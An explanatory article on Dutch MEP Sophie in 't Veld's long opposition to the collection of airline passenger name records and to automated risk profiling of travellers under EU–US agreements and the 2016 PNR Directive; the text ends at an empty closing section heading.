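# Sophie in 't Veld on passenger name records and the automated profiling of travellers

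## Passenger name records and in 't Veld's part in the disputes over them

Sophie in 't Veld is a Dutch politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2004 to 2024, mostly as a member of the liberal party Democrats 66. For much of that time, she opposed the mass collection of airline booking data, first by the United States and then by European Union member states.

### What a passenger name record contains

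A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file that an airline or travel agent keeps on a booking. Airlines created these files to sell tickets and run flights. The House of Lords European Union Committee's *Fifteenth Report* reproduces the list of fields the European Commission wanted when it proposed an EU scheme in 2007. The list includes booking and travel dates, names, postal and e-mail addresses, telephone numbers, payment details with the billing address, the full itinerary, frequent-flyer information, the travel agent and general remarks. It also covers whether the passenger checked in, failed to turn up or bought a ticket at the last minute.

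Few records are complete. The American list of 2004 had 34 possible fields, but records more often contained about ten, according to the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, from a 2007 inquiry. The fields for remarks and special requests caused the most worry. A request for halal food points to a passenger's religion, and a request for assistance may point to an illness.

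Advance passenger information (API) is a smaller set of data than PNR, containing the identity details in a passport and the basic facts of the flight. The Commission explained the difference when it made its 2007 proposal, which is summarised in *Use of passenger name record (PNR) for law enforcement purposes* on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's legislative files. API data are accurate because they come from an official document, but in the Commission's view they help only to spot people already on an alert list. PNR data hold more and can arrive earlier, and officials can use them to assess how risky a passenger is and to find links between known suspects and people not previously suspected.

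In 't Veld put a lot of weight on this difference. In April 2008 she told the same Lords committee that Meg Hillier, the British minister responsible for the policy, had credited PNR with identifying a murderer or a rapist (House of Lords European Union Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2008). In 't Veld thought this impossible because police identify people from API data, and booking data can at most support a case that they have begun on other grounds. She overstated the point. Her own *Draft Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2012) lists passport numbers among the things a PNR can contain, and a name with a credit card and an address will often be enough to find someone.

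She made a better point about reliability, telling the Lords that a company that only needs to send a bill does not much care whether the name or address on file is correct. The Lords committee had heard a similar warning in 2007 but did not think it settled the matter. It reasoned that the more fields officials have, the more likely they are to identify the right person, even if some of the fields are wrong.

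### The American demand and the airlines' dilemma

In November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September, the United States adopted the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which authorised American customs and transport security officials to require access to PNR data. A booking record may show things a passport does not, such as who paid, who else is on the booking and how late the traveller booked. Joaquín Bayo Delgado, then the assistant European Data Protection Supervisor (a post in the EU's own privacy watchdog), told the House of Lords European Union Committee that the authorities hoped to use the data both to identify passengers and to deduce what they intended to do.

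The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive allowed companies to send personal data to a foreign country only if that country ensured an adequate level of protection, and the Commission had decided that the United States did not. Airlines that handed over their records therefore broke EU law and risked fines from national data protection authorities, while those that refused risked fines in the United States and, eventually, the loss of their landing rights there.

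The Commission dealt with the problem by obtaining promises from Washington and then declaring American protection adequate. The American negotiators first asked for 38 data fields, to be kept for 50 years, and settled for 34 fields, to be kept for three and a half years. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the national data protection authorities met, had judged 20 of the 38 fields acceptable and the other 18 excessive. The House of Lords European Union Committee noticed that the four fields the Americans gave up were all among the acceptable 20, so all 18 excessive fields remained.

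In January 2004 the working party advised that the American promises still did not justify a finding of adequacy. The Commission made the finding anyway on 14 May, and the two sides signed the first EU–US agreement on 28 May. The promises were "undertakings" which, by their own terms, created no rights for anyone, so a passenger whose data had been mishandled could not rely on them in court.

### A court victory that backfired

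The Parliament asked the European Court of Justice to annul the Commission's finding and the Council's decision to conclude the agreement. It argued that the two institutions had used the wrong legal powers and that the transfers violated fundamental rights. The Court's judgment of 30 May 2006 dealt only with the question of powers.

The European Court of Justice set out its reasoning in *The Court annuls the Council decision concerning the conclusion of an agreement* (2006). The Commission had relied on the Data Protection Directive, which did not apply to data processing for public security or criminal law. Airlines collect booking data for a commercial purpose, but the transfer to American customs served public security. It therefore fell outside the directive, and the Commission could not use the directive to approve it. The Court annulled the Council's decision for the same reason. It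 did not examine the fundamental-rights arguments, and it kept the existing arrangement in force until 30 September 2006.

Winning the case reduced the Parliament's influence. Security matters then fell under a part of the EU treaties that let governments decide among themselves. The Council based the replacement agreement on that part, so, as Parltrack records, it did not have to consult the Parliament formally and the Court had no jurisdiction. "We basically sidelined ourselves," in 't Veld told the Lords two years later.

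In 't Veld had taken her seat in the European Parliament in July 2004, weeks after the first agreement was signed. By 2006 she was the Parliament's rapporteur on the negotiations with the United States, the member who drafts its position. Her recommendation, which the full Parliament adopted on 7 September 2006, did not call for an end to the transfers. According to the Parliament's summary, she wanted a short-term agreement to cover the gap until November 2007, followed by a common international approach to passenger data. She wanted European passengers to have the same protection as American citizens. She also wanted airlines to "push" the data by sending it themselves, instead of the "pull" method, in which American officials took it from the airlines' reservation systems.

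An interim agreement followed in October 2006 and a longer one in July 2007. The 2007 text raised the storage period to 15 years. It also cut the number of data fields from 34 to 19, but only by merging them, and in 't Veld told the Lords that the data were still the same. The Parliament adopted a highly critical resolution that month, almost unanimously by her account, but could do nothing more.

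### Rapporteur on Europe's own scheme and on Australia

In November 2007 the Commission proposed that the EU set up its own PNR scheme. Each member state would create a passenger information unit to receive the booking data of everyone flying to or from countries outside the EU, assess the passengers and pass on the names of those who needed a closer look. The data would be kept for five years, then for another eight under restricted access. The Parliament's civil liberties committee, which handles data protection and policing, made in 't Veld its rapporteur.

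The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission had not shown the scheme to be necessary or proportionate. In November 2008 the Parliament demanded a proper justification in a resolution passed by 512 votes to 5, with 19 abstentions. According to Parltrack, the resolution also accepted that police should have the tools they need, "including access to data". The governments had still not agreed on a text when the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, and the proposal lapsed.

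She was also rapporteur in 2008 on an agreement to send European booking data to the Australian customs service. In her recommendation, she criticised the Council for concluding the agreement without any parliamentary approval and called its limits on what the data could be used for "totally inadequate". She objected that Australia would receive the same categories of data as the United States, but welcomed the protection that Australian privacy law would give EU citizens. Parliament backed her recommendation on 22 October 2008 by 610 votes to 29, with 47 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *Evaluation of the Australia-EU PNR agreement*.

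### The votes of 2012 and 2016

The Lisbon Treaty let the Parliament veto such international agreements, and the majorities behind in 't Veld shrank once the Parliament's votes had consequences. In 2010 the Council asked the Parliament to consent to the 2007 agreement with the United States, which the two sides were already applying provisionally. The Parliament postponed its vote and set conditions for any future deal, including proof that mass collection was necessary and a ban on using the data for profiling. The Commission then renegotiated with the United States and presented a new text at the end of 2011.

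In 't Veld, again the rapporteur, found that the new text failed to meet many of those conditions, and on 1 February 2012 she proposed that the Parliament refuse consent. The civil liberties committee voted on 27 March. The European Citizen's *Report on EU-US PNR Treaty rejected in Committee* (2012), a blog post published the next day, records 23 votes for her recommendation, 31 against and 1 abstention. The committee then reversed her draft to recommend consent. As a result, the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement*, a summary of the file, misleadingly credits her with drafting a report in favour of the agreement she had asked her colleagues to reject.

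The full Parliament approved the agreement on 19 April 2012 by 409 votes to 226, with 33 abstentions, after rejecting a proposal to ask the Court of Justice for its opinion first. WiredGov's *Parliament gives green light to air passenger data deal with the US* (2012) records that in 't Veld voted against the agreement and took her name off the report. *EU Parliament agrees to EU-US PNR Agreement* (2012), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the deal, reports that most conservatives and many social democrats defended the agreement as unsatisfactory but better than none. That argument had some force, because American law would still have required the data, and without an agreement the airlines would have been in the same position as in 2003. Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner responsible, also said the new text protected passengers better than the 2007 one because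 American officials would now mask names and contact details after six months.

Meanwhile the Commission had revived the European scheme in 2011 as a directive, which needed the Parliament's agreement. The rapporteur, the British Conservative Timothy Kirkhope, supported it. In 't Veld was shadow rapporteur for the liberals, which meant that she followed the file and negotiated on it for her group. In April 2013 the civil liberties committee voted by 30 to 25 to reject the proposal. In June the full Parliament sent it back to the committee, where it stayed until the terrorist attacks in Paris in 2015. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, a legal history of the scheme, says those attacks finally hurried the law through. In July 2015 the committee gave Kirkhope a mandate to negotiate with the governments, by 36 votes to 14 with 8 abstentions.

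The result was Directive (EU) 2016/681, the PNR Directive. Airlines must send the booking data of all passengers on flights between the EU and other countries to the passenger information units, and a member state may extend the duty to flights within the EU. The units may compare the data with police databases or with "pre-determined criteria", which are risk rules. They keep the data for five years and mask the identifying details after six months.

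The European Parliament's *Use of passenger name record (PNR) data* (2016) gives the final vote on the PNR Directive, held on 14 April 2016, as 461 to 179 with 9 abstentions. In 't Veld voted against it. She had also tabled amendments to change the substance of the compromise, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives its approval and puts finishing touches* described her as "staunchly opposed" to the end. Six years later, the Court of Justice upheld the Directive but interpreted it much more narrowly than its supporters had.

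### The conditions behind her opposition

Despite this voting record, in 't Veld did not oppose all police use of booking data. She told the House of Lords European Union Committee in 2008 that she knew of no colleague in the European Parliament who objected in principle to using such data for security, but that the law had to make clear from the start what the authorities could and could not do with it. Later in the hearing, she said that if the police had a concrete investigation and followed the proper procedure, they should get the information they needed, including sensitive information. When Lord Teverson, a member of the committee, suggested that she was really saying the system would be a good thing if it had a clear purpose, kept to it and worked, she replied, "Yes, and with the legal safeguards in place."

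Some of her other answers at that hearing were less conditional. The committee's chairman asked her about British police who scan every number plate on a motorway to find stolen cars and wanted drivers. She thought this was wrong, and asked why anyone would put every person on the road under surveillance. Better results from the cameras would not obviously resolve that objection.

In 't Veld did, though, accept one passenger data scheme that covered everyone, the agreement with Australia that the EU renegotiated in 2011. The Parliament gave its consent that October. The new agreement still applied to all passengers, suspected or not, but it prohibited any processing of sensitive data. In her 2012 report advising against the American agreement, in 't Veld treated the Australian one as "sufficiently consistent" with the Parliament's criteria and criticised the American text for departing from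 it.

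## Automated risk assessment of travellers and her objections to it

In 't Veld objected mainly to the proactive use of booking data, which means drawing up risk profiles that the authorities can then apply to people they know nothing about. Annemie Turtelboom, the Belgian home affairs minister, distinguished this from reactive and real-time use when she spoke for the Council in November 2010, in the debate recorded in the European Parliament's *EU external strategy on Passenger Name Record (PNR)* (2010). Reactive use means going back to old records, for example to find out who travelled with a man the police have arrested. Real-time use means checking the passengers on a flight that is about to leave or land.

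Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, said in the same debate that both reactive and proactive use were out of the question in principle. In 't Veld did not go that far. She asked for "some further discussion" of profiling and spent most of her speech on whether mass collection was necessary at all. She had already accepted targeted searches, which are mostly reactive, though this was hard to reconcile with her dislike of long storage, since police can only search past bookings if someone has kept them.

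### How an assessment works under the PNR Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), the PNR Directive, provides for all three uses. An airline sends the booking data for a flight to the passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure, and again once everyone has boarded. The unit deletes any data not on the permitted list. It can then compare the records with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also profile passengers by comparing their records with pre-determined criteria, where a match means only that a booking resembles a pattern. According to the Directive's preamble, the purpose is to identify people whom nobody suspected before the assessment.

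A member of the unit's staff must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or customs, who decide what to do. The police and customs may not take a decision that significantly affects a person solely because of the automated processing. The unit also answers reasoned requests from the police about specific cases, the kind of search in 't Veld accepted. It can analyse its stored records to write new criteria.

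An invented rule shows how the criteria can pick out a traveller unknown to the authorities. Suppose a unit looking for cocaine couriers gives a booking 40 points if the journey starts in a certain South American city, 30 if the passenger booked less than two days before departure and 30 if the passenger paid in cash. Any booking with at least 90 points is a match. A woman in that city learns that her father has died in Madrid and pays cash for a seat on the next day's flight. She scores 100. A courier from the same city whose employers bought his ticket three weeks ago with a credit card scores 40 and is not matched. The person who reviews the woman's match will find that the data are correct and that the rule worked as designed, but will not find the reason for her trip in the booking.

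Glouftsios and Leese (2022) describe real rules much like this in *Epistemic fusion*, a study of passenger information units. They interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021, nine of them from three national units. Their simplified example adds points for being male, being under thirty, paying in cash, carrying heavy luggage, flying late at night and changing planes. To write a rule, a unit may retrace the journeys of known offenders or use software to look for patterns in old records. Often it starts with a tip from a police force or customs service that knows how a particular network travels. Some units were also exploring machine learning before the Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems in 2022.

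Staff then try the rule on stored records to see how many hits it would have produced. If there are too many, they change the points, raise the threshold or add a condition. One interviewee's rule of thumb was no more than two hits per flight. That limit is based on how many hits airport officers can handle, not on how many dangerous people are on the plane.

The interviewees acknowledged that the rules are often wrong. One told Glouftsios and Leese that "in most cases, the hits are good guys". Another thought the method suited drug trafficking, because couriers keep using the same routes and sort of luggage, but would not find sex offenders, who have no standard way of travelling. Bad data cause further errors. One analyst found a "Mr Extra Seat" who seemed to be on seventy flights at once, because the system had merged the bookings of people who paid for a second seat.

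### The comparison with marketing

In 't Veld had raised the problem of wrong guesses in 2008. Lord Marlesford, a member of the British committee that questioned her that April, asked whether she opposed profiling as a concept or only some uses of it. She began her answer, printed in the House of Lords European Union Committee's *The Passenger Name Record (PNR) Framework Decision* (2008), by saying that profiling is "not very effective". She said the authorities had borrowed the method from marketing, where a company may work out that people who drive a Volvo and go on holiday with Club Med are likely to eat at a certain restaurant. The company is happy if it is right about, say, 5% of them, but she thought this was not good enough for security.

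The 5% figure was only an illustration. Whether such a rate is too low depends on what the authorities are looking for and what they do to the people they flag. If one passenger in 10,000 carries drugs, a rule that is right one time in twenty finds couriers 500 times as often as random checks do. A customs service might reasonably accept nineteen fruitless bag searches for each courier it finds. Terrorism is a harder case because attackers are so rare that almost everyone flagged by even a good rule will be innocent, and there are few past cases on which to base one. In 't Veld was talking about schemes that governments had justified mainly as a way to fight terrorism, so the objection was serious.

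The rest of her answer was weaker. She cited the American terrorist watch list, which had close to a million entries and many mistakes. She also cited a finding by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that border staff were so busy with people on the list that they missed wanted criminals entering the country. But a watch list consists of named individuals, so its errors are weak evidence about whether risk rules work.

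Marlesford argued that border officers have always profiled. Customs officers watch the people walking through the green channel and pull some of them out because of how they look or behave. In 't Veld agreed that this happens, but thought that officers' instincts were not very effective either. If she was right about that, a written rule could be an improvement, since a passenger information unit can test it on old data and correct it. Marlesford's comparison is weaker on scale, because a customs officer looks at the people who walk past, whereas a unit can assess everyone on every flight and keeps their records for years.

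### The resolution of November 2008

At the same hearing, in 't Veld said she had seen no evidence that profiling could prevent attacks. A security official from Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, had recently told her and her colleagues that booking data were useful for catching petty criminals and for very specific searches. In November she included this argument in the resolution on the EU's planned scheme, which she tabled for the civil liberties committee. The Parliament passed it almost unanimously.

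In its 2008 resolution *EU and PNR data*, the European Parliament accepted that booking data may be very useful as additional evidence in an investigation into known terrorism suspects and their associates. It found no evidence that the data help in mass automated searches for potential terrorists based on risk criteria. Following the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, it wanted any profiling to be "intelligence-led, based on individual cases and factual parameters". It also wanted passenger information units to do nothing except forward data, so that only the competent authorities could assess risks, and only as part of an inquiry.

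The demand about the units would have removed the core of the Commission's scheme. The Commission wanted the units to assess passengers in order to find people whom nobody was investigating yet.

The European Commission rejected the resolution's finding in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution* (2009), stating that there was evidence for mass automated searches and that these were "the main use of PNR data". It cited the growing number of countries that wanted to use such data, and experts from seven countries who had testified before the civil liberties committee in May 2008. The reply contained no figures, and governments' growing interest in a method does not show that it has caught any terrorists.

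The 2016 Directive mostly followed the Commission. It requires each unit to be a crime-fighting authority or a branch of one, which partly meets the Parliament's demand about who should assess risks. But the units can assess every passenger without an inquiry.

### Who has to explain

In 't Veld thought a false positive did harm even if it never led to an arrest. She told the Lords that the authorities used to need a good reason to investigate a person, but "now it is the other way round" and people have to explain why they are not guilty. She described a Dutch woman who received a speeding ticket from a place 150 kilometres from where she and her car had been. Someone had been driving with fake number plates, and the woman had great difficulty proving it.

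In 't Veld also used herself as an example. American border officers took her out of the queue for extra screening every time she visited. On her last trip, an officer became suspicious of a European Parliament document that looked like a passport. When she told him where it came from, he asked what the European Parliament was.

Neither story is a clear case of profiling. The Dutch woman was the victim of mistaken identity, and in 't Veld offered no evidence that a risk rule made the Americans keep choosing her. She also admitted that the burden of proof had not shifted in court, and that border guards had pulled people aside on a hunch long before databases existed. The woman flying to her father's funeral illustrates the argument better, because she has to account for her journey even though nobody has confused her with someone else or entered her data wrongly.

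Lord Dear, a career police officer, defended the number-plate cameras that in 't Veld had criticised. He suggested that a system can check everyone and trouble only the guilty, since officers stop drivers only when almost certain that they are uninsured or in a stolen car. The cameras can do this because they look up a recorded fact, but a risk rule gives no such certainty. Meg Hillier, the British minister, had a better defence. She told the House of Lords European Union Committee that the passenger screening system spared most travellers, because officers no longer had to stop so many people of no interest. That is a benefit, but not for the people whom a rule wrongly selects.

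Cecilia Malmström, the EU commissioner responsible, replied in the 2010 debate that EU law did not allow a machine alone to take a decision that significantly affected someone. She said a human should verify the result and the person concerned should have a chance to explain their point of view.

The human check is useful because a reviewer can throw out nonsense data, or recognise that a pensioner booked through a suspicious travel agency only because it is the one in her neighbourhood. But a reviewer who has only a booking to look at often cannot tell an innocent traveller from a guilty one, and leaves the question to an officer at the airport. Malmström offered the chance to explain as a safeguard, but in those cases it is very close to what in 't Veld was complaining about.

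Glouftsios and Leese agree with in 't Veld on this point. They write that profiling reverses the presumption of innocence, because officers stop people for fitting a rule rather than on evidence that they have committed an offence. This fairly describes what happens at the airport, but it goes too far as a statement about criminal law, since a prosecutor still has to prove the case.

### Her request for her own records

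In 't Veld also tried to find out what information the American authorities held about her, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, later represented her in court. In November 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security published a notice about its Automated Targeting System, which combines booking data with immigration, customs and watch-list records to produce a "risk assessment" of each traveller crossing the border. According to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, nobody had told the European Parliament about the system before the notice, despite the long negotiations over the same data. The complaint adds that Franco Frattini, then the EU commissioner for justice and security, told the Parliament in December 2006 that the system's handling of booking data broke American commitments.

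The American government maintained that people of any nationality could obtain their passenger records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 't Veld tested this in October 2007 by requesting hers. The Department of Homeland Security replied in March 2008 that it had found nothing. She appealed, and in June it conceded that its customs agency might have records. She then sued the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and State. In a statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, she said her case showed that getting access to such data was "very difficult, if not impossible".

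The customs agency gave her 28 pages. Eight contained booking data from the Automated Targeting System, and the other 20 came from searches of the agency's other databases. It is unclear whether she had to sue to get them. *In 't Veld v. Department of Homeland Security*, the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, places the release before the lawsuit, but her complaint states that the agency had not yet answered her.

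By the time of the ruling, Homeland Security was the only defendant left, and the parties disputed whether it had searched properly. In 't Veld's expert, Edward Hasbrouck, argued that airline systems can split a surname like hers in several ways and that the department should have tried them all. A customs official, David Dodson, replied that he had searched under four versions of the surname and two passport numbers. He added that the government's system does not hold complete copies of airline records and that officials search it differently. Judge Rosemary Collyer accepted his account and ruled for the department on 15 December 2008.

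In 't Veld lost, but Collyer ruled only on the department's search for records, not on whether profiling is lawful or fair. Her opinion does not mention a risk assessment among the released pages, and in 't Veld did not contest the passages that the department had blacked out. More than a year after her request, in 't Veld had some of her booking data but, as far as the opinion shows, no explanation of why officers kept taking her out of the queue. US Customs and Border Protection was still using the Automated Targeting System in 2025.

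### Discrimination

The 2008 resolution called for a ban on any profiling based on ethnicity, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, gender, age or medical condition. The PNR Directive forbids criteria based on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sexual life or orientation. It does not list nationality, gender or age, although it also requires units to apply their criteria without discrimination. Interviews by Glouftsios and Leese suggest that these characteristics are tempting to use. One person described a possible pattern for drug couriers: women aged 17 to 25 from a particular member state who travel alone and book the day before.

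Hillier had assured the Lords in March 2008 that the British system matched behaviour, such as where passengers bought their tickets, how they paid, which passport, airline and route they used, and perhaps who travelled with them. She said it did not single out passengers for ordering a halal or kosher meal, and that officers had stopped fewer people from ethnic minorities since the pilot scheme introduced booking data. This could be a strong reply to in 't Veld, because it suggests that rules can be less biased than officers' instincts. But Hillier gave no numbers, and she did not say whether stops of other passengers had fallen just as much.

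Hillier also defended the use of nationality. When Marlesford remarked that a traveller's origin and passport may be very relevant, she agreed and described a visit to Sydney airport. Officers there had found a number of forged Greek passports, so for a couple of weeks they stopped everyone travelling on a Greek passport. Hillier thought this was very tough on genuine Greek travellers but proportionate. In 't Veld's resolution demanded a ban that, on its plain wording, would have covered this practice.

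Some legal scholars reject the popular claim that analysing booking data is inherently discriminatory. They have a point, since a rule about late bookings makes no reference to anyone's origin. The danger is that permitted criteria can act as proxies for forbidden ones. If a rule gives points for a certain route and for paying in cash, most of the people it flags may belong to a single ethnic group, even though ethnicity is not one of its criteria. A list of forbidden criteria will not reveal this. Someone would have to count how many people of each ethnicity the rule selects, and the Directive makes that difficult because it also prohibits the units from collecting data on ethnicity.

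## In 't Veld's demand for proof that mass collection is necessary

In 't Veld's case against collecting everyone's booking data was mostly about the burden of proof. She argued that mass collection limits fundamental rights, and that EU law allows such a limit only if it is necessary and proportionate to a stated purpose. In her view, whoever proposes the collection has to prove that it meets this test, and nobody had done so.

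### Rights, purposes and the burden of proof

The rights at stake are respect for private life and the protection of personal data, in Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2022 the CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, found that the fields of a booking record taken together can reveal a passenger's relationships, finances, diet or health. It called the interference with both rights "undeniably serious". Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had wondered in April 2016 what was so terribly sensitive about a seat number. His speech appears in the European Parliament's *Uporaba podataka iz evidencije podataka o putnicima (EU PNR)* (2016), the Croatian edition of the debate on the PNR Directive. A seat number alone does reveal very little, but given the court's findings about the whole record, in 't Veld was right at least that the interference is serious.

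Even a serious interference can be lawful, but the Charter requires it to be necessary, and its aim must be important enough to justify the harm. The Court interprets necessity strictly where personal data are concerned. A measure is not necessary just because it is useful. Opening everyone's post would probably help the police catch some criminals, but few people would call it necessary.

Whether a measure is necessary depends on what it is for. In 't Veld told the House of Lords European Union Committee in 2008 that governments justified mass collection by the fight against terrorism and serious crime, but offered the arrest of small-time drug smugglers as evidence that it worked. She was glad that the police caught smugglers, but thought the arrests were no proof that mass collection served its stated purpose. She also wanted the law to define the purpose in advance, because otherwise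 a citizen who complains that an authority has misused personal data has no case.

The PNR Directive partly addressed her concerns. It covers terrorism and a list of serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, treats these purposes as exhaustive and ordinary crime as excluded. There is still pressure to extend them. A Danish paper for the Council in 2025 raised the possible use of travel data for border management and migration, according to *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*, an article by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe.

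In 't Veld told the Lords that if supporters of mass collection were so convinced it was necessary, they must have the evidence. Franco Frattini, the commissioner who proposed the first EU scheme, had only said he believed it was necessary. She asked whether the Lords would let a government spend 20 million on infrastructure because it believed the work would be useful. She also rejected secrecy as an excuse, saying officials could give figures without operational details, in a closed meeting if necessary.

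She made the legal point most clearly in November 2010, in the debate on new agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. According to the European Parliament record, she said she was willing to believe the Council and the Commission, but they had to substantiate their claim. "The proportionality test is not a political test; it is a legal test," she said. A parliamentary majority could not make a disproportionate agreement lawful, and if a court later ruled against the agreements, "we look like idiots". She also supported a sunset clause, under which an agreement would expire unless the parties renewed it, so supporters would have had to prove their case again.

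Annemie Turtelboom, speaking for the Council, had said that the attacks on New York and the failed attack on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit made the importance of booking data clear. The Detroit case is weak support for her claim, because the United States was already receiving European booking data when that flight took off in December 2009. The case is evidence that a threat existed, but not that collecting the data stops it.

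In 't Veld separated law from politics too sharply. Judges can ask for evidence that a system works and that milder measures would not, but they still have to decide how much intrusion a given gain in security is worth, and they cannot settle that with statistics alone.

### Ten conditions for the American agreement

The Parliament turned the demand for proof into conditions in two resolutions of 2010, which it adopted almost unanimously. In 't Veld listed them in her draft recommendation of February 2012:

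1. Factual evidence must show that mass collection and storage are necessary for each stated purpose.
2. Less intrusive means must be unable to achieve the same end.
3. The purpose must be strictly limited to fighting terrorism and serious transnational crime, with clear legal definitions.
4. The agreement must comply with national and European data protection law.
5. Airlines must send the data themselves (the "push" method).
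6. Nobody may use the data for data mining or profiling under any circumstances.
7. The receiving country may pass data to other countries only in line with EU standards.
8. It must share its results immediately with European authorities.
9. The EU must base its decision on the treaty article about data protection.
10. There must be independent review, judicial oversight and democratic control.

In 't Veld acknowledged that she and the other groups' negotiators had received information that justified specific uses in well-defined circumstances, and that anecdotes and site visits had helped to explain some of them. But the Parliament had asked for a detailed justification of reactive, real-time and proactive use, for both terrorism and serious transnational crime, and the Commission had not supplied these six justifications.

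She also found that the Commission had not properly explored alternatives, such as identifying suspects from passport data or from ESTA, the online form that visitors complete before flying to the United States without a visa. It was reasonable to ask for this, but such data mainly help to find people who are already on a list. The alternative was adequate only if there was no need to find suspects who were not yet on a list, and the two sides disagreed about that need.

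Her strongest findings were about Article 4, which set out what the Americans could use the data for. Its definitions of terrorism and transnational crime were open-ended because they contained words such as "including" and "in particular". It also allowed any use that a court ordered. The Commission's own lawyers had said in May 2011 that this "cannot be regarded as a meaningful purpose limitation". Another paragraph let officials use booking data to pick out travellers for closer questioning at the border. In 't Veld suspected that border control had remained a purpose in its own right, and the Article 29 Working Party thought the paragraph pointed to the use of profiles, which would have broken the sixth condition.

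The agreement also let the Department of Homeland Security use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the 2004 agreement had banned. The department had to delete such data within 30 days, but in 't Veld could not tell what would happen to copies it had already passed to other countries.

Each agreement had lengthened the storage period. Under the new text, officials could retrieve records for 10 years in cases of transnational crime and 15 years in cases of terrorism, after which the department would keep them indefinitely in anonymised form. In 't Veld described this as an increase from three and a half years to indefinite retention. The comparison is a little unfair, because under the 2004 agreement records that officials had opened were kept for another eight years, and anonymous records no longer concern an identifiable person. However, the working party doubted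 that the department could truly anonymise the records, and asked why it needed them at all.

### The debate of April 2016

When the Parliament debated the PNR Directive on 13 April 2016, in 't Veld said that her liberal group had argued bitterly over it but agreed on several demands. The group wanted a regulation that would apply at once, a single European system instead of 28 national ones, targeted collection of data, and a requirement that countries share the results of their analysis. She said the conservative groups and the governments had refused all of this.

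The British government had already tried targeted collection. In the pilot of its border system, it collected booking data only on selected higher-risk routes, and it told the Lords that this showed its approach was proportionate. The objection to targeting is that criminals can change their route. The Commission later made a similar argument, relying on an earlier opinion of the Court, that leaving out some passengers or places of origin would defeat the purpose of searching among everyone.

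Timothy Kirkhope, the rapporteur, opposed compulsory sharing, arguing that exchanging all personal data, whether necessary or not, would breach data protection principles. But in 't Veld had asked only for the sharing of results, which is much less than all personal data. Her worry was justified, since the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) found that a significant number of member states had never passed booking data to another country on their own initiative.

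She doubted whether the Directive would bring real security or "just fake security", a phrase she had used with the Lords in 2008. She had told them that a clever terrorist would find the gaps in such schemes. She had also said that the authorities had information about the attackers before the 11 September attacks and the Madrid bombings but failed to use or share it. She also asked whether judges would scrap the Directive "in Karlsruhe or Luxembourg", the seats of Germany's constitutional court and the EU's Court of Justice. The question was pointed because the Luxembourg court had annulled the EU's directive on storing telephone and internet records two years before.

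Kirkhope mainly argued that without the Directive there would be no European rules on how long authorities could keep booking data, who could see them or how a passenger could seek redress. Common rules could benefit passengers in Britain, which had run its own system for a decade, and in other countries with national laws. But according to the Commission's review, most member states had no such system before the Directive and had to build one. In those countries, the Directive introduced both the collection and the safeguards. Kirkhope's argument supports regulating existing systems, but does not show that every country needed one.

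Arnaud Danjean, a French conservative, called it "almost indecent" for colleagues to claim that booking data would not have prevented the attacks in Paris and Brussels. He argued that nobody could say exactly what would have prevented them and that the police had not yet broken up the networks responsible. He was right that the critics could not know, but supporters could not know that the data would have helped either, and in 't Veld thought it was up to them to prove that collecting it was necessary. If a possible future benefit were enough, governments could justify collecting almost any data.

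### The figures from the British pilot

In 't Veld had told the Lords that the proof she wanted was the number of "bad guys" caught, of attacks stopped and of false positives. At that hearing, Baroness Garden of Frognal gave her figures from Project Semaphore, the British pilot. The project had processed over 50 million passenger movements, which led to over 21,000 alerts and contributed to over 1,700 arrests.

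So officers received an alert for about one journey in 2,400, and about one alert in twelve led to an arrest. The Home Office's final totals were slightly different, at 47 million movements, over 20,000 alerts and more than 1,800 "arrests and other interventions".

The one-in-twelve rate is weak evidence of how useful booking data is, even though it looks good for a system that screens millions of people. Most of the data came from passports, which officials compared with watch lists of known people. The pilot began in January 2005 but did not process booking data until October, and then only on some routes. A wanted man arrested because his passport matched a list would count among the 1,700 even if his booking record played no part.

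We also cannot treat the other eleven alerts as mistakes. The Home Office issued about 200 alerts a month just to monitor the movements of sex offenders. If it did so throughout the 39-month pilot, these would make up more than a third of the total. In other cases, officials chose an administrative penalty instead of criminal charges. The figures also do not include a count of prevented attacks.

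Tom Dodd, the Home Office official responsible for border policy, told the Lords that he could not give a breakdown of arrests that resulted from booking data. Officers combined it with other data and intelligence, so its contribution was extremely difficult to isolate. He added that nobody judges door-to-door questioning or covert surveillance simply by the number of convictions.

Dodd was right that several pieces of evidence often solve a case together. But police knock on doors after a crime, in the area where it happened, whereas this system would eventually collect data on most people who crossed the border. Dodd could also have given a partial answer, because his officials reviewed each match with a risk profile by hand before deciding whether to issue an alert. They could have counted those alerts separately and followed up what happened. This would have tested the use of booking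 data that in 't Veld objected to most, though it would not have measured the data's whole value.

In 't Veld answered Baroness Garden with a remark she had heard from someone in law enforcement, that a person searching for a needle should not "make the haystack bigger". An officer who already has a suspect's name can find it in a large database about as easily as in a small one, so the remark does not apply to that kind of search. It is more convincing about profiling, where each additional innocent passenger is another chance of a false match.

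Two years later, EDRi's *PNR used to investigate innocent travellers and turn them into suspects* (2010) reported that British police had investigated the booking data of 47,000 innocent people in 2009. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of guilty people the police found.

### European figures and the problem of rare targets

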